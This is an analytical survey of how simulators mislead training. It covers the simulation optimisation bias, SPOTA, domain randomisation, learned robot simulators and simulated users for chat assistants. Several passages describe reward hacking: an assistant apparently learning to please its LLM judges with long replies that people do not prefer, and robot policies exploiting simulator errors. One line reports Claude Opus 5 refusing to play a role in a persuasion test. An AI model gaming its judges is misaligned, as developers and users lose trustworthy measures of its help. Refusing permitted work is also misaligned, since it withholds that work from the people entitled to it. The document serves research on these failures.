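The method has a good record. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, describe a 2017 system that trained on synthetic images with random textures and lighting, and then located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. Later researchers also randomised masses, friction and delays. OpenAI widened the ranges as its policy improved, and the policy went on to manipulate a real Rubik's Cube with a robot hand.

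### Why optimised scores are too high

Let $J(\pi,\xi)$ be the average total reward of policy $\pi$ in a simulator with physical settings $\xi$. The developer wants a high $J(\pi)$, the average over the whole distribution of settings. Training can only maximise $\hat J_n(\pi)$, the average over $n$ simulators drawn from it. The simulation optimisation bias is the amount by which the best score on the sample exceeds, on average, the best score on the whole distribution:

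$$b_n = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_\pi \hat J_n(\pi)\big] - \max_\pi J(\pi).$$

This bias is never negative. Take any fixed policy $\pi'$. On every sample, the best score is at least the score of $\pi'$, so $\max_\pi \hat J_n(\pi) \ge \hat J_n(\pi')$. Averaging both sides over all possible samples gives $\mathbb{E}[\max_\pi \hat J_n(\pi)] \ge J(\pi')$. Since this is true of every policy, it is true of the one with the highest $J$. In short, an average of maxima is at least the maximum of the average. (Muratore and colleagues get the same result from Jensen's inequality.)

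Suppose there are only two kinds of simulator, with low and high friction, and each is equally likely. The developer can choose among three policies, with these invented scores:

| Policy | Low friction | High friction | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 100 | 40 | 70 |
| Forceful | 40 | 100 | 70 |
| Compromise | 80 | 80 | 80 |

If the developer trains on one simulator of either kind, some policy will score 100 on it. The best average over both kinds is only 80, so the bias is 20. If the developer draws two simulators at random, half the samples contain two of the same kind and have a best score of 100. The other half contain one of each and have a best score of 80. The average best score is 90, so the bias falls to 10. Muratore and colleagues prove in general that the bias never grows as the developer adds simulators.

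Training on one low-friction simulator produces the gentle policy, which scores 100 there and averages 70 over both kinds of simulator. Bias accounts for 20 points of that 30-point difference, and the other 10 arise because the developer chose the gentle policy when the compromise would have been better.

### The optimality gap and its estimate

Those 10 points are the gentle policy's optimality gap, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one over the whole distribution. For a candidate policy $\pi_c$,

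$$G(\pi_c) = \max_\pi J(\pi) - J(\pi_c).$$

Nobody can compute $G$ directly, because it requires the best policy for infinitely many simulators. It can be estimated from $n$ fresh simulators by comparing the candidate with the best policy for that sample:

$$\hat G_n(\pi_c) = \max_\pi \hat J_n(\pi) - \hat J_n(\pi_c).$$

Because the simulators are fresh, the candidate's average score on them is an unbiased estimate of $J(\pi_c)$. The average value of $\hat G_n(\pi_c)$ is therefore $\mathbb{E}[\max_\pi \hat J_n(\pi)] - J(\pi_c)$. Subtracting $G(\pi_c)$ cancels the candidate's score and leaves the bias:

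$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat G_n(\pi_c)\big] - G(\pi_c) = b_n \ge 0.$$

So the estimate is, on average, at least as large as the true gap, but a single estimate can be too small. If the developer tests the gentle policy on one fresh low-friction simulator, no policy beats it, so the estimated gap is 0 when the true gap is 10. On a high-friction simulator, the estimate is 60. The two estimates average 30, which is the true gap of 10 plus the bias of 20.

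Muratore and colleagues illustrate the same point with a person in a catapult, on either Mars or Venus, who wants to fly as low as possible. With 30 samples, the true gap was about 4.23 metres, the estimate 4.97 and the bias 0.91. In some of their 100 repetitions, the estimate fell below the true gap. The estimate above is only 0.74 metres larger than the true gap, probably because each candidate here was a near-optimal choice for the same 30 samples, so it scores better on them than it would on new ones.

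### The algorithm

SPOTA replaces the unknown best policy for each sample with one that it trains:

1. Draw five simulators and train a candidate on them. Muratore and colleagues used PPO, one of the two algorithms in the RAGEN experiments.
2. Draw one fresh simulator, copy the candidate, and train the copy on the fresh simulator. The trained copy is a "reference solution".
3. Run the candidate and the reference solution on that simulator, with the same starting positions and sensor noise, and subtract the candidate's score from the other.
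4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 20 reference solutions, each with its own fresh simulator.
5. Compute a 95% upper confidence bound on the average difference. If it is no higher than a chosen threshold, stop and keep the candidate. Otherwise, start again with more simulators for both the candidate and the reference solutions.

SPOTA computes the confidence bound with the bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty of an average by resampling the data. It draws 1,000 new sets from the measured differences and averages each set. The bound is twice the original average, minus the 5th percentile of the new averages. If the original average were 40 and the 5th percentile 33, the bound would be 47.

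The thresholds were 50 points for the ball-balancer and 60 for a cart-pole, a cart that moves along a rail to keep a pole upright. A policy earns at most 1 point per time step, and a simulated ball-balancer attempt lasts up to 2,000 steps. So 50 points is 2.5% of the maximum, or about 6% if later rewards are discounted as in training.

The 95% figure is somewhat too high. SPOTA checks the bound after every round and stops the first time it passes, so a policy whose gap is too large gets several chances to pass by luck.

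A falling bound is also weaker evidence of progress than it seems, because it can fall even if the candidate stays the same. The number of fresh simulators per reference solution grows each round, which reduces the bias in the estimate. In the friction example, the compromise policy's true gap is zero, but its estimated gap averages 20 with one fresh simulator and 10 with two.

Each round of measurement requires 21 training runs, and with these settings only a fifth of the simulated training data goes into the policy that the developer will use. Muratore and colleagues accept that training one policy on all the data would probably make it more robust, but then there would be nothing to compare it with.

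### Over-fitting or unfinished training

Muratore and colleagues present the estimated gap as a measure of over-fitting to the training simulators, but the gap could also be large because the candidate had not finished learning the task. Each reference solution begins as a copy of the candidate and trains for another 400 iterations, and this extra training alone could make the copy better. The estimate therefore mixes optimisation error with loss in transfer, two of the terms in the three-term split used earlier.

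To help tell over-fitting from undertraining, the developer could train another copy of the candidate for the same 400 iterations on its original simulators, then test it on the fresh ones. If the copy improved on the fresh simulators about as much as the reference solutions did, the candidate was probably undertrained. If it improved only on the original simulators, more training of the same kind would not help, and the developer should add simulators. This test would add one run to the 21 that each round already needs.

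Low estimates can also mislead, because all the reference solutions start from the candidate. If PPO is stuck on a mediocre strategy, the reference solutions may stay stuck on it too and show almost no gap. Muratore and colleagues call this dependence on the optimiser the method's most notable limitation. They suggest computing the reference solutions with classical control methods, though this requires equations describing the machine and a suitable reward.

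A reference solution sometimes does worse than the candidate on its own simulator, which should be impossible for a true optimum. SPOTA then looks for a better solution among the other 19 reference solutions, and if there is none, it counts the difference as zero. These failures became more common in later rounds. Muratore and colleagues attribute this to the candidate and reference solutions becoming more alike as the sets of simulators grew.

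### Results in simulation and on real machines

SPOTA was compared with two other methods. One was plain PPO, trained on a single simulator with the manufacturer's values. The other was EPOpt, which also randomises the simulator but concentrates on the worst outcomes (here, the bottom 20%) instead of the average.

In simulation, Muratore and colleagues changed one physical quantity at a time and ran each policy 360 times at every setting. The plain PPO policies lost performance more quickly as the ball's mass, the friction or the delay moved away from the manufacturer's values. SPOTA and EPOpt maintained their performance over a wider range, though EPOpt performed somewhat worse under normal conditions in exchange for doing better in hard ones. SPOTA's final bounds were 46.42 for the ball-balancer and 55.14 for the cart-pole. Both are below their thresholds because SPOTA stops only when that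 condition is met.

The policies then ran on the real machines with no further training. Each policy ran 40 times on the ball-balancer, from eight starting positions, and 10 times on the cart-pole. The plain PPO policies had solved both tasks in simulation, but they failed in all but 2 attempts on the ball-balancer and in every attempt on the cart-pole. The policies trained with SPOTA and EPOpt succeeded in most cases.

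This is strong evidence for domain randomisation on these two machines, but it provides little evidence about SPOTA's stopping rule, because EPOpt transferred as well without the rule. A better test would be to run candidates from every round on the real machine and check whether those with smaller bounds did better.

All the policies did worse on the real cart-pole than in simulation. Muratore and colleagues suspect a worn plastic gear, whose effects their simulator did not include. SPOTA could not have detected this problem, because its fresh simulators come from the same distribution as the training ones and also omit those effects. The bound applies to the real machine only if that distribution covers it, which they say nobody can guarantee.

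### Stopping when most models no longer agree

*Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) describes a stopping rule that takes less computation. Its simulators are neural networks that learn from recorded data to predict the effects of a robot's movements. The networks in a set all learn from the same data, but they start from different random weights and see the data in a different order, so they make somewhat different mistakes. The "real" system in the experiments was also a physics simulator, with tasks such as making a snake-like figure swim.

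The policy trains on all the networks together. After every five updates, the algorithm counts the networks in which the policy's predicted score has improved. Training continues while the score improves in more than 70% of the networks, which means at least four out of five. If the policy keeps failing this check for 25 updates, the algorithm pauses training, collects new data from the real system and retrains the networks.

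With only one network, the swimmer's predicted score rose while its real score fell, which is the pattern of over-optimisation. With several networks, an improvement that depends on one network's mistake is unlikely to appear in the others. If the score rises in one network and falls in the other four, the policy is probably exploiting that one network. A fall in all five suggests a bad update. The rule stops training in either case, but a developer could tell the two cases apart by looking at the separate scores.

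Kurutach and colleagues also tried stopping according to the policy's real score, and found that this was not the best rule. They think it stopped training too cautiously, so the policy explored too little and the networks learned from poorer data. That result applies to a loop in which every stop leads to more data collection, and a developer choosing a final policy would still want the real score.

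Counting improvements takes far less computation than SPOTA because it needs no extra policies. But it does not estimate how much better the policy could be, and it uses only networks the policy trained on. It would also miss a mistake that all the networks had learned from the same data.

### Robotics in 2025 and 2026

He and Xu's survey of November 2026 lists predicting whether a policy will transfer as a problem that is still open, and reports that developers still choose randomisation ranges largely by trial and error. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) instead adjusts the randomisation according to how well policies score on the real robot, so unlike SPOTA, it needs real data.

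Researchers now often check a finished policy by running it in a different physics engine, the software that calculates movement and contact. In *Booster Lab*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) train walking policies for a humanoid robot in Isaac Lab with domain randomisation, then test them in MuJoCo and Webots before using the robot. If a policy fails at any stage, they may change the randomisation ranges and retrain. *HERO* (2026) describes a similar move from Isaac to MuJoCo for a robot that grasps objects. In *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), the researchers first checked their MuJoCo model against the real robot, which makes a failure in MuJoCo more informative.

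A second engine can reveal problems that fresh draws from the first would miss. Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PolySim*, trained a simulated humanoid to copy 14 movements in each of three engines, then tested the policies in all three and in MuJoCo. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Trained in | Tested in IsaacGym | Tested in IsaacSim | Tested in Genesis | Tested in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
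| IsaacGym | 100.0 | 32.1 | 22.9 | 50.0 |
| IsaacSim | 14.3 | 95.7 | 60.0 | 3.6 |
| Genesis | 4.3 | 72.1 | 100.0 | 12.1 |

The IsaacSim policy has a transfer gap of 92 points in MuJoCo. MuJoCo's difficulty explains part of this gap but leaves much of it unexplained, since the IsaacGym policy succeeded there half the time. A policy trained in all three engines reached 56.4% in MuJoCo. Lei and colleagues emphasise that this is 52.8 points better than training in IsaacSim alone, but it is only 6.4 points better than training in IsaacGym alone.

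None of those policies were trained with randomised physical settings. On a single movement, Lei and colleagues also tested policies trained with this randomisation in IsaacGym or IsaacSim. Each succeeded only 10% of the time in MuJoCo, while the policy trained in three engines succeeded every time. Lei and colleagues argue that changing an engine's settings doesn't change its basic way of calculating contact and motion, so the randomised versions remain similar.

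The clearest evidence of this limit comes from Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*. Their domain-randomised walking policy succeeded in 94.1% of attempts within its training ranges and 89.5% when they widened the ranges by 10%. They then added springiness to the joints in MuJoCo, an effect that no setting in training could produce. Of three policies from separate training runs, two collapsed and the other made no forward progress. A developer who had seen only the small drop from widening the ranges might reasonably have thought the policy was robust. On the real robot, the domain-randomised policies walked across a laboratory floor but all fell on a soft gym mat.

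Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, trained seven policies to swing up the pole of a cart-pole, and only one worked on the real machine. In simulation without added noise, six of the seven got the pole upright in all 100 attempts. With strong noise, only the policy that worked on the real machine still succeeded every time, while the others succeeded between 0 and 88 times. That policy had trained with three motor settings randomised by up to 5%, while policies trained with more settings randomised by up to 10% failed. Xu and Tran treat this as limited evidence because they trained each policy only once, but they conclude that reward alone is not enough for choosing a controller. Their separate policy for keeping the pole upright, trained on one accurate simulator with no randomisation, also worked on the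 real machine.

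## Chat assistants tested on other simulators and on 283 people

A roboticist can check a simulator's results by running the policy on the real machine, and the equivalent for a chat assistant is a test with people. For *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (May 2026), Suh, Raj and colleagues at Berkeley trained copies of one assistant on different simulated users, tested each copy on simulated users it had not trained on, and had 283 people choose between some of the copies. The copy that people liked best also scored highest with the unfamiliar simulated users. But another copy scored much higher than the untrained model with those simulated users, although people liked it no better.

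### Five simulated users

The assistant was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters. Suh and colleagues trained a separate copy on each of four simulated users and kept the starting model, the algorithm and the scoring the same. All four simulated users were versions of one 14-billion-parameter model:

- The basic role-player follows a prompt to act as a human user with a particular aim, and writes all of the user's messages. Most earlier work on training assistants used this kind.
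- The role-player with real openings starts with a message that a real person once sent to a chatbot and makes up the rest.
- The role-player with personas also starts with a real message, but its prompt may tell it to be impatient, type carelessly or ask about unrelated things.
- The fine-tuned simulator learned to predict users' next messages from 268,636 conversations that people had with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It too starts with a real message.

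A fifth simulated user learned from 224,501 other conversations, mostly with newer OpenAI models. The researchers used it only for testing.

Each simulated conversation is based on a language model's summary of what the user wanted in a real one. The simulated user sees this summary, but the assistant has to work out the aim from the conversation, which lasts at most five exchanges. Two other language models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, also see the summary and then rate the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The reward is the average of their ratings. Each assistant was trained with GRPO for about 300 updates, or roughly 100,000 simulated conversations.

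The researchers kept the checkpoint with the best validation reward at the point where the reward levelled off. Their results therefore compare the starting model with one trained checkpoint and can't show whether a score rose and then fell in between.

### Scores with unfamiliar simulated users

The table gives average scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100, on about 18,000 held-out tasks. Each column after the second shows one assistant, named after the simulated user it trained on.

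| Simulated user in the test | Starting model | Basic role-player | Real openings | Personas | Fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fifth simulator (test only) | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

As in Lemon and Liu's table, only scores in the same row can be compared directly, because some simulated users are harder to help. The starting model, which had not trained with any of them, scored 7.6 points lower with the fine-tuned simulator than with the basic role-player. The fine-tuned simulator is vaguer and holds back more information.

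Below, "the role-play assistant" is the one trained on the basic role-player, and "the real-data assistant" is the one trained on the fine-tuned simulator.

During training, the role-play assistant's transfer gap between its own simulated user and the fine-tuned simulator grew from 7.6 points to 15.6. Its score rose by 20.0 points with its own simulated user, which rules out an optimisation failure. Its score also rose with the fine-tuned simulator, by 12.0 points, so this isn't over-optimisation as defined here either.

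The basic role-player was nearly useless for choosing between the four trained assistants, because their scores with it were all within about a point of one another. With either fine-tuned simulator, their scores spanned nearly 10 points. The Bigram caller in the Cambridge experiment had the same weakness as the basic role-player.

The real-data assistant scored slightly higher than two other assistants on the simulators those assistants were trained with. On the role-player with real openings, it scored 87.5, compared with 86.8 for the assistant trained on that simulator. On the role-player with personas, it scored 84.8, compared with 83.8. Those two training runs therefore stopped a little short of the best possible score on their own simulators. The published margins of error are only 0.2 to 0.4 points, but they cover the choice of test conversations and not random variation between training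 runs, and each assistant comes from a single run.

The assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator led the assistant trained with personas by 2.2 points when tested on that simulator, and by 6.0 points on the fifth simulator, which none of the assistants had trained on. Familiarity with the test simulator therefore doesn't explain the lead.

### Longer conversations

The gap between assistants also grew with conversation length when the fine-tuned simulator played the user. Suh and colleagues compared the real-data assistant with the one trained on role-play with real openings, and averaged their scores separately for each conversation length. Both assistants' scores fell in longer conversations with the fine-tuned simulator, and the score of the assistant trained on role-play fell faster. Both scores stayed roughly flat when the role-player with real openings played the user.

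This fits the idea that mistakes compound. An assistant that handles an unfamiliar message badly gets an even less familiar reply. But conversations of different lengths may also involve different tasks, since a user who gets a good answer can leave early.

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* gives a mathematical limit on this effect. For a fixed policy $\pi$ and a conversation of $H$ turns,

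$$|J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)| \;\le\; R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\delta_i.$$

Here $J_{\text{real}}$ and $J_{\text{sim}}$ are the policy's total rewards with real and simulated users, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one turn, and $\delta_i$ measures how much the simulated user's choice of reply at turn $i$ differs from a real user's. Early differences add more to the sum because they affect every later turn. If every $\delta_i$ equals $\delta$, the sum is $\delta H(H+1)/2$, which is $15\delta$ for five turns and $55\delta$ for ten.

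That limit assumes a reward at every turn. The judges in the Berkeley experiment gave one score per conversation, so by the same argument the limit there grows only in proportion to the number of turns. In either case, the actual gap may be much smaller than the limit.

### Real messages and real people

Suh and colleagues ran two tests without a simulated user. The first used WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations that stop just before the chatbot's last reply. The assistant writes that reply, and three language models that were not used in training (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) vote on whether it meets each item on a checklist.

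In the second test, which used human participants, the researchers randomly assigned each person to work on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Participants chose a topic from a list and saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side. They picked the better reply, explained why and continued the conversation from it, repeating this for at least five turns. At least 90 people took part in each of the three comparisons.

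The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the first assistant named won, counting ties as half a win. It includes 95% intervals for the people's choices.

| Comparison | WildBench | People | Interval for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play assistant against starting model | 55.4 | 50.6 | 46.5 to 54.9 |
| Real-data assistant against starting model | 68.4 | 58.1 | 54.3 to 61.8 |
| Real-data assistant against role-play assistant | 63.9 | 57.3 | 53.4 to 61.1 |

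People clearly preferred the real-data assistant to both of the others, though they still chose the other reply about four times in ten. They showed no preference between the role-play assistant and the starting model. The interval allows for a small advantage, up to about 55% of choices, but not a large one.

The role-play assistant's score rose with its own simulated user but stayed flat with people. The real-data assistant did better with the same people, so there was room to improve, and a ceiling on the score does not explain the flat result. Most of what the role-play assistant had learned apparently did not help them.

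The matched test would have missed people's preference between the two trained assistants, which scored 88.5 and 88.7 with the basic role-player. The mismatched simulators ranked them in the same order as people did. This agrees with the restaurant experiment by Shi and colleagues, though the evidence here covers only two trained assistants and their starting model. The test on people didn't include the assistants trained with real openings or personas.

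### Why people didn't notice a 12-point gain

The mismatched test overstated the role-play assistant's improvement. That assistant gained 12 points with the fine-tuned simulator, more than half of the real-data assistant's 21.6-point gain. The published margins of error imply that scores vary by about 27 points from one conversation to another. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the role-play assistant should beat the starting model in about 62% of head-to-head comparisons, well above the range that fits the people's choices.

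The judges are the most obvious possible cause. The separate judges scored only WildBench. The cross-simulator table reports "average test reward" on the 0-to-10 scale of the two training judges, so those two almost certainly produced its scores. An assistant that had learned what these judges score highly would keep that advantage whichever simulator played the user. Every trained assistant did gain at least 11.9 points with every simulated user.

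On WildBench, which used different judges, the role-play assistant met 53.6% of checklist items and the starting model met 51.1%, a much smaller gain. The participants' comments are also consistent with this. They often found the role-play assistant thorough and polished but stiff and full of bullet points, and the starting model concise and direct. The training judges' instructions allow the top score only for replies with "thorough and accurate information". A judge following those instructions could easily reward a long draft that a person writing a short blog post would not want.

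But the assistants all trained with the same judges, and people did prefer the real-data assistant. If both trained assistants learned to please the judges about equally, the resulting advantage cancels out when they are compared with each other, but not when either is compared with the starting model. This would explain why the table was right about how the two trained assistants compare but wrong about the improvement from training.

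The tasks also differed. The table covers whatever people had asked OpenAI's chatbots, including coding and mathematics, while the participants only wrote prose. The role-play assistant may have improved mainly at things the participants never asked for. On WildBench, it trailed the real-data assistant by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing, its largest deficit, but not significantly in coding or mathematics. So the study concentrated on the kind of task where the role-play assistant was relatively weak. Testing this explanation would require comparing the role-play assistant with the starting model on each kind of task, which the paper doesn't do.

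The side-by-side format probably made all the differences smaller. Because each conversation continued from the preferred reply, each assistant worked from a history that the other had partly written. If one asked a useful question, the other also benefited from the answer. In the simulated tests, a single assistant wrote all the replies in a conversation.

Flaws shared by the simulated users are harder to rule out. The simulated users didn't award the scores, so a flaw could affect the scores only through what they wrote. For example, if none of them complained about overlong replies, the role-play assistant would have smoother conversations with them than with people. The fine-tuned simulator is most reliable when the assistant writes like GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and Suh and colleagues acknowledge that it may become unrealistic as training changes the assistant's style. WildBench has no simulated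 user, so the small gain there fits shared flaws in the simulated users as well as it fits the explanation about judges.

Shared judges seem the most likely main cause, because they can explain why the gain appears with every simulated user but nearly disappears with other judges and with people. Someone could check this with fairly little work by having the WildBench judges rescore the simulated conversations, which the researchers released. If the 12-point gain shrank to almost nothing, the training judges were responsible. If it remained, the tasks or the simulated users would need a closer look.

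### What fine-tuning on real conversations added

Making the role-players more realistic helped, but not enough to match the fine-tuned simulator. On WildBench, the assistant trained with real openings beat the role-play assistant 55.2% of the time. Adding personas made no measurable difference, with a win rate of 51.0% and a margin of 2.8. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained with personas 58.5% of the time.

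A larger model made a better simulator only with fine-tuning. When the researchers switched the role-player with personas to a newer 32-billion-parameter model, the trained assistant's win rate over the starting model went from 61.3% to 63.3%, a difference within the margin of error. With fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the win rates were 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%. When asked to play a user, a more capable model may write more fluently than many real users do.

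It is less clear that an assistant needs a simulated user at all. Suh and colleagues also used the same judges and algorithm to train an assistant to write single replies in recorded conversations. On WildBench, this assistant won 49.3% of comparisons with the real-data assistant, effectively a tie, though WildBench favours this method because the test has the same format as the training. In whole conversations with the five simulated users, the real-data assistant led by about 1 to 2 points. Most of the benefit seems to come from training on real users' messages, and a smaller part from practising conversation.

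### An earlier test with game partners

Simulated partners also exaggerated the differences between agents in an earlier study, which used a cooking game. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play a simplified version of *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for 20 points. Some agents trained with copies of themselves, and others with a model that imitated human players.

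The researchers had about 16 recorded games between people for each of five kitchens. They split the recordings in half, trained an imitation model on each half, and used one model to train agents and the other only to test them. Agents trained with copies of themselves scored very well with those copies but far worse with the test model. Agents trained with the first imitation model did much better with the test model.

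Only part of the drop occurred because the test model was a poor cook. To estimate the best score possible with that partner, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly on the test model. This agent scored lower than the self-trained agents did with their own copies, but far higher than they did with the test model.

Sixty people then played with the agents. The agents trained with human imitation did better than the self-trained ones in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Their overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the agents' habits. For example, one self-trained agent kept to its usual route even when a person was standing in the way, and people learned to move. The test model never adapted, so simulation made a rigid agent look worse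 than it would be with people.

In both this study and the Berkeley one, tests on the mismatched simulator correctly ranked the agent trained on human data higher, but showed larger differences between agents than tests with people did. A developer can reasonably use such a test to choose between agents, but it may not reliably predict how much better one will be.

Carroll and colleagues also considered whether their human model helped only because it was more varied, rather than because it resembled people. They thought this unlikely because agents trained with a population of other agents had the same problems as the self-trained ones, but they couldn't rule it out.

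Training with varied partners also has limits if they all share the same preference. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent trained with a varied pool of partners that all made onion soup, the most efficient choice. When a person wanted to make tomato soup, the agent spoiled it. Testing the agent with another partner from the same pool would not have exposed the problem. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) follows the earlier design, testing agents first with a model built from held-out human games and then with people.

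### Nine unfamiliar users

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues at Meta and two universities tested their agents with nine unfamiliar user models. Their own simulated user, also called MIMESIS, has 9 billion parameters. They trained it on 21.2 million examples of human conversation, then on 2,155 conversations in which users had reported their private thoughts. They also trained it in 13 awkward habits, such as adding requirements late or judging an answer by an unstated standard.

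The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter agent for 100 updates with either GPT-5.5 or MIMESIS simulating the user, and tested it in eight environments. Averaged over nine user models, the overall score was 18.5 for the untrained agent, 26.1 after training with GPT-5.5 and 29.5 after training with MIMESIS. The agent trained with MIMESIS led the one trained with GPT-5.5 by 1.5 to 4.6 points, depending on the user model. The lead was 4.3 points even when the user model was GPT-5.6, which is closely related to GPT-5.5.

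With nine test users, the result can't depend on one model's oddities, as it could in LOGIGEN. One of the nine, Osim-8B, isn't independent of MIMESIS, because it comes from a project whose data and training tasks MIMESIS also used. This overlap can't explain the lead, which was just as large with several commercial models. But *MIMESIS* reports no test of these agents with people, and the Berkeley results suggest caution about how much of a 3.4-point average lead people would notice.

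The overall scores also hide a decline on PersuadeGym, a persuasion task that was part of the training. The agent trained with GPT-5.5 scored lower than the untrained agent with eight of the nine user models, and the average over those eight fell from 44.0 to 34.6. The ninth, Claude Opus 5, refused to play the role. Training with MIMESIS left the average nearly unchanged, at 43.7.

This could be over-optimisation, with the agent learning arguments that work only on GPT-5.5, or the agent may have become worse at persuasion in general, perhaps because it was learning four other tasks at the same time. Comparing its PersuadeGym scores with GPT-5.5 before and after training would show which explanation is right, but the published tables don't include those scores.

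## ANYmal D: a walking robot trained in a learned simulator

Roboticists can build a simulator of a machine from recordings, just as the fine-tuned simulated user in the Berkeley experiment learned from recordings how people reply to a chatbot. Kurutach and colleagues did this with neural networks. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) examined such a simulator of a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. Singh trained policies in several versions of the simulator and tested them in a separate physics model. Some policies did very well in the simulator they trained in but fell over in the physics model. Others stood still or learned to end each episode as soon as it began.

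### How a learned simulator works

*Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) introduced the simulator. ANYmal D has 12 motorised joints and receives new target positions for them 50 times a second. The simulator is a neural network that takes the robot's last 32 states and the commands sent to its joints, then predicts the next state. Each state is a list of 45 numbers, such as the body's speed and each joint's angle. To simulate a longer movement, the program treats the prediction as the robot's new state, gets the next command from the policy and predicts again. Each training update uses 100 of these "imagined" steps, or two seconds of movement.

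An error in one prediction becomes part of the input to the next, so errors can build up. The policy can also exploit them. Li and colleagues found that the predicted reward at first exceeded the true reward for this reason. The gap narrowed as training continued and fresh data corrected the network.

In a follow-up, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained policies without collecting fresh data. They gave the network five output heads, which each make their own prediction. The heads tend to disagree more where the recordings are sparse, so the training reward includes a penalty for disagreement:

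$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \lambda u_t.$$

Here $r_t$ is the ordinary reward at step $t$, mostly for following the commanded speed, $u_t$ is the disagreement, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high imagined rewards but failed when tested outside the network, often colliding with things or not walking at all. With $\lambda$ at 1.0, the policy walked, but at 2.0 or above, the robot stood in place or barely moved.

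### The audit and its limits

Li and colleagues released their code, a trained network, a walking policy and 200 seconds of walking recorded in a physics simulator. Singh rebuilt the network and confirmed that its outputs and gradients exactly matched those of the released code. Singh trained the rebuilt simulators on about 8,000 recorded transitions (steps from one state to the next), compared with the 6 million that Li and colleagues report using.

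For the mismatched simulator, Singh built a model of the robot by hand in the MuJoCo physics engine. The released policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in this simulator, so a competent policy can walk there.

Singh, an independent researcher working alone, did the training on a 2017 laptop. The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, and nothing was run on a real robot. Most policies trained for 500 updates, a fifth of the number Li and colleagues used.

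### High imagined returns and falls in physics

In a pilot, Singh trained one policy in the released simulator and one in each of three rebuilt simulators.

| Training simulator | Imagined return | Physics episodes ending in a fall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 2.07 | 10 |
| Rebuilt, first | 5.13 | 100 |
| Rebuilt, second | 3.95 | 100 |
| Rebuilt, third | 3.79 | 100 |

A developer who trusted the matched scores would have ranked the only useful policy last. The three policies that fell had earned high returns where they trained, so optimisation failure is unlikely to explain their falls. Two other policies could walk in the physics model, so it was not impossibly hard.

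The imagined returns are not strictly comparable, though, because the rebuilt simulators had only one head and therefore no disagreement penalty, which may explain part of their higher returns. The 10% figure is also optimistic, since two policies from the released simulator fell in 35% and 31% of episodes in a later test. The pilot tested only finished policies, so it doesn't show whether their performance in physics rose before it fell.

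### Why the policies fell

None of the 10,000 recorded rows contains a fall, so the part of the network that predicts the end of an episode had no examples to learn from. In the rebuilt simulators, at most 0.2% of imagined episodes ended in a fall. Even when Singh supplied the robot's true movements just before a fall, these simulators predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the released simulator also missed all eight falls of the policy trained in it in the same test. The policies differed more clearly in how far they had moved from the recorded data. The states and commands of the failed policies lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the data than those of Li and colleagues' policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the released simulator. The network's predictions are little better than guesses far from the data, and reinforcement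 learning favours behaviour whose results the network overestimates.

Singh calls this model exploitation, which fits the high returns. But the policies also often had to leave the data just to follow their instructions, because only 12.8% of the walking speeds and turning rates set in training were close to any in the recording.

Recordings without falls can still be useful. Li and colleagues also used such recordings, taken from a real robot, and point out that the network then has to be accurate only for a narrow range of good walking, while the penalty discourages the policy from leaving that range. They found this insufficient for fully stable training and suggest adding simulated data. Dai, Yang and colleagues (*Beyond Domain Randomization*, 2026) instead record a two-legged robot under a mixture of policies, including unfinished checkpoints and versions with added noise. They argue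 that a network trained on data from a single policy would predict plausible but wrong movements outside that data. They also limit how far the new policy can move from its starting point, so the recordings don't need to cover everything.

### Policies that stand still

Singh next trained policies in eight compressed copies of the released simulator. The policies from the two most damaged copies never fell in the physics model, because they stood still whatever the command. Singh had planned to judge policies by the training reward, recalculated in the physics model. On that measure, the two copies ranked third and fourth of nine simulators, ahead of one whose policies walked.

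Singh therefore introduced a walking score, which gives each step the value

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\|v-c\|^2+(\omega-c_\omega)^2}{0.25}\right),$$

where $v$ and $\omega$ are the robot's velocity and turning rate, and $c$ and $c_\omega$ are the commanded ones. Every step after a fall scores zero. A robot that turns correctly but is 0.5 metres per second off the commanded speed scores $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. Li and colleagues' policy averages 0.942, while standing still averages 0.069. By this score, only the released simulator and its two least compressed copies produced walking policies. A mismatched simulator had not been enough to reveal this, because the original score was too generous to a robot that did nothing.

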